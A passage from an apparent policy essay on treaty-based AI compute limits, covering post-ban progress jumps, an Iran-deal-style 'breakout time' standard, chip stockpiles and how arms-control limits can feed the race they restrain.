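*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that efficiency gains depend on growing training runs. If so, a compute limit would slow progress while it was in force, but the missing gains could appear as soon as large runs became legal again, so the jump afterwards might be larger.

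The objection is strong when a limit bans only training and ends on a known date. If research and chip production were also restricted, less progress would accumulate during the ban, and raising the limit in steps would let developers use that progress more gradually. Three fivefold increases, six months apart, would close the 125-fold gap in stages, although each increase would still need a safety condition.

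### Breakout time

A proposal from September 2026, written shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. These include fully automated AI research and the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was similarly meant to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The proposed margin is wide because forecasts of AI progress are poor, and it is meant to give governments at least one year to react even if the estimate is wrong.

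The author believes today's leading models are only one or two years from full recursive self-improvement, so a freeze at the present level would come too late. The author therefore suggests destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips.

An invented example shows how much a violator's stock of chips matters, even when the limit on training is the same for everyone. Suppose dangerous capabilities need 100 times the permitted effective compute, and efficiency triples every year. A violator with no spare chips would have to wait 4.2 years for efficiency to rise 100-fold. One with enough chips for a run at ten times the limit would wait 2.1 years, and one with enough for a run at 100 times the limit could begin at once.

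The permitted level would also change. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the authority might withdraw the strongest permitted model. A breakout rule is harder than an ordinary ceiling to use as a licence for the race, because the permitted level falls as the danger gets closer.

It is also much harder to apply to AI. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, but they have no instrument that measures how far a model is from automating AI research. They also could not confirm that a company had destroyed GPT-6, and by the author's estimate the models that anyone can download are only six to eight months behind the best. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, but the author blames the deal's collapse on politics, not on this part of its design.

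### What drafting can prevent

Myrdal, Senghaas and later critics described six ways in which a limit can feed the race it is supposed to restrain. The simplest to prevent on paper is the permissive ceiling, a limit high enough to allow what the parties already plan to do. MIRI's limit avoids this because it is about a five-hundredth of the largest known training run, which is too low for anyone's existing plans. To avoid it with a higher limit, negotiators would need to know those plans. Companies mostly keep them secret, so governments should have to declare the runs planned in their countries before negotiators set the limit.

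The drafting of a compute limit can only partly stop competition from shifting to activities the limit doesn't cover. A treaty can count further training of existing models towards the limit and restrict research, but companies will still compete to get more out of the models they have, since serving customers is the main permitted use of their chips. A cap on chip production would restrict all of these forms of competition at once, but it would also make AI services scarcer.

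*The Closing Window* raises the danger that a government expecting talks may buy chips to trade away or to keep as a hidden reserve. A limit on the size of a training run does not reward buying chips to trade if the limit is the same for every country. If the treaty also limits how many chips each country may own, it can base each allowance on what the country had before the talks began. These terms can remove most of the value of buying chips to bargain with, but a hidden reserve would still help a country break out of the treaty.

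No clause can stop senators from demanding something in return for their votes. For New START, they got money for nuclear laboratories and missiles. For an AI treaty, they might demand subsidies for data centres, or a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, as Anthropic's draft bill would have done. A cap on chip production would limit what the government could offer, but what senators got within that limit would depend on how badly the president needed their votes.

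Complacency is also mainly a political problem, though drafting can affect it somewhat. The 1963 test ban seems to have calmed American activists partly because it was permanent and removed the fallout. A compute limit could require a yearly public report on how much capability it now permits, so that voters would hear when a fixed limit had let effective compute rise 27-fold. Karnofsky gave similar advice about companies' voluntary promises to pause at dangerous capabilities, urging supporters to say openly that the promises were not enough. In the carbon tax experiments, this kind of candour restored support for the stronger measure.

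The remaining objection is that a limit legitimises the owners of dangerous technology. MIRI's draft would apply the same training ban to the United States and China as to everyone else, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five members keep their nuclear weapons. But those two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council, each with a veto, and their companies could keep running models that newcomers would not be allowed to match. Scher and colleagues would offer other countries access to AI infrastructure, and the council could admit more members. The drafters cannot control whether those countries accept this as fair. Japan, for example, signed the naval ratio in 1922, but its navy spent the next twelve years getting the country out of it.
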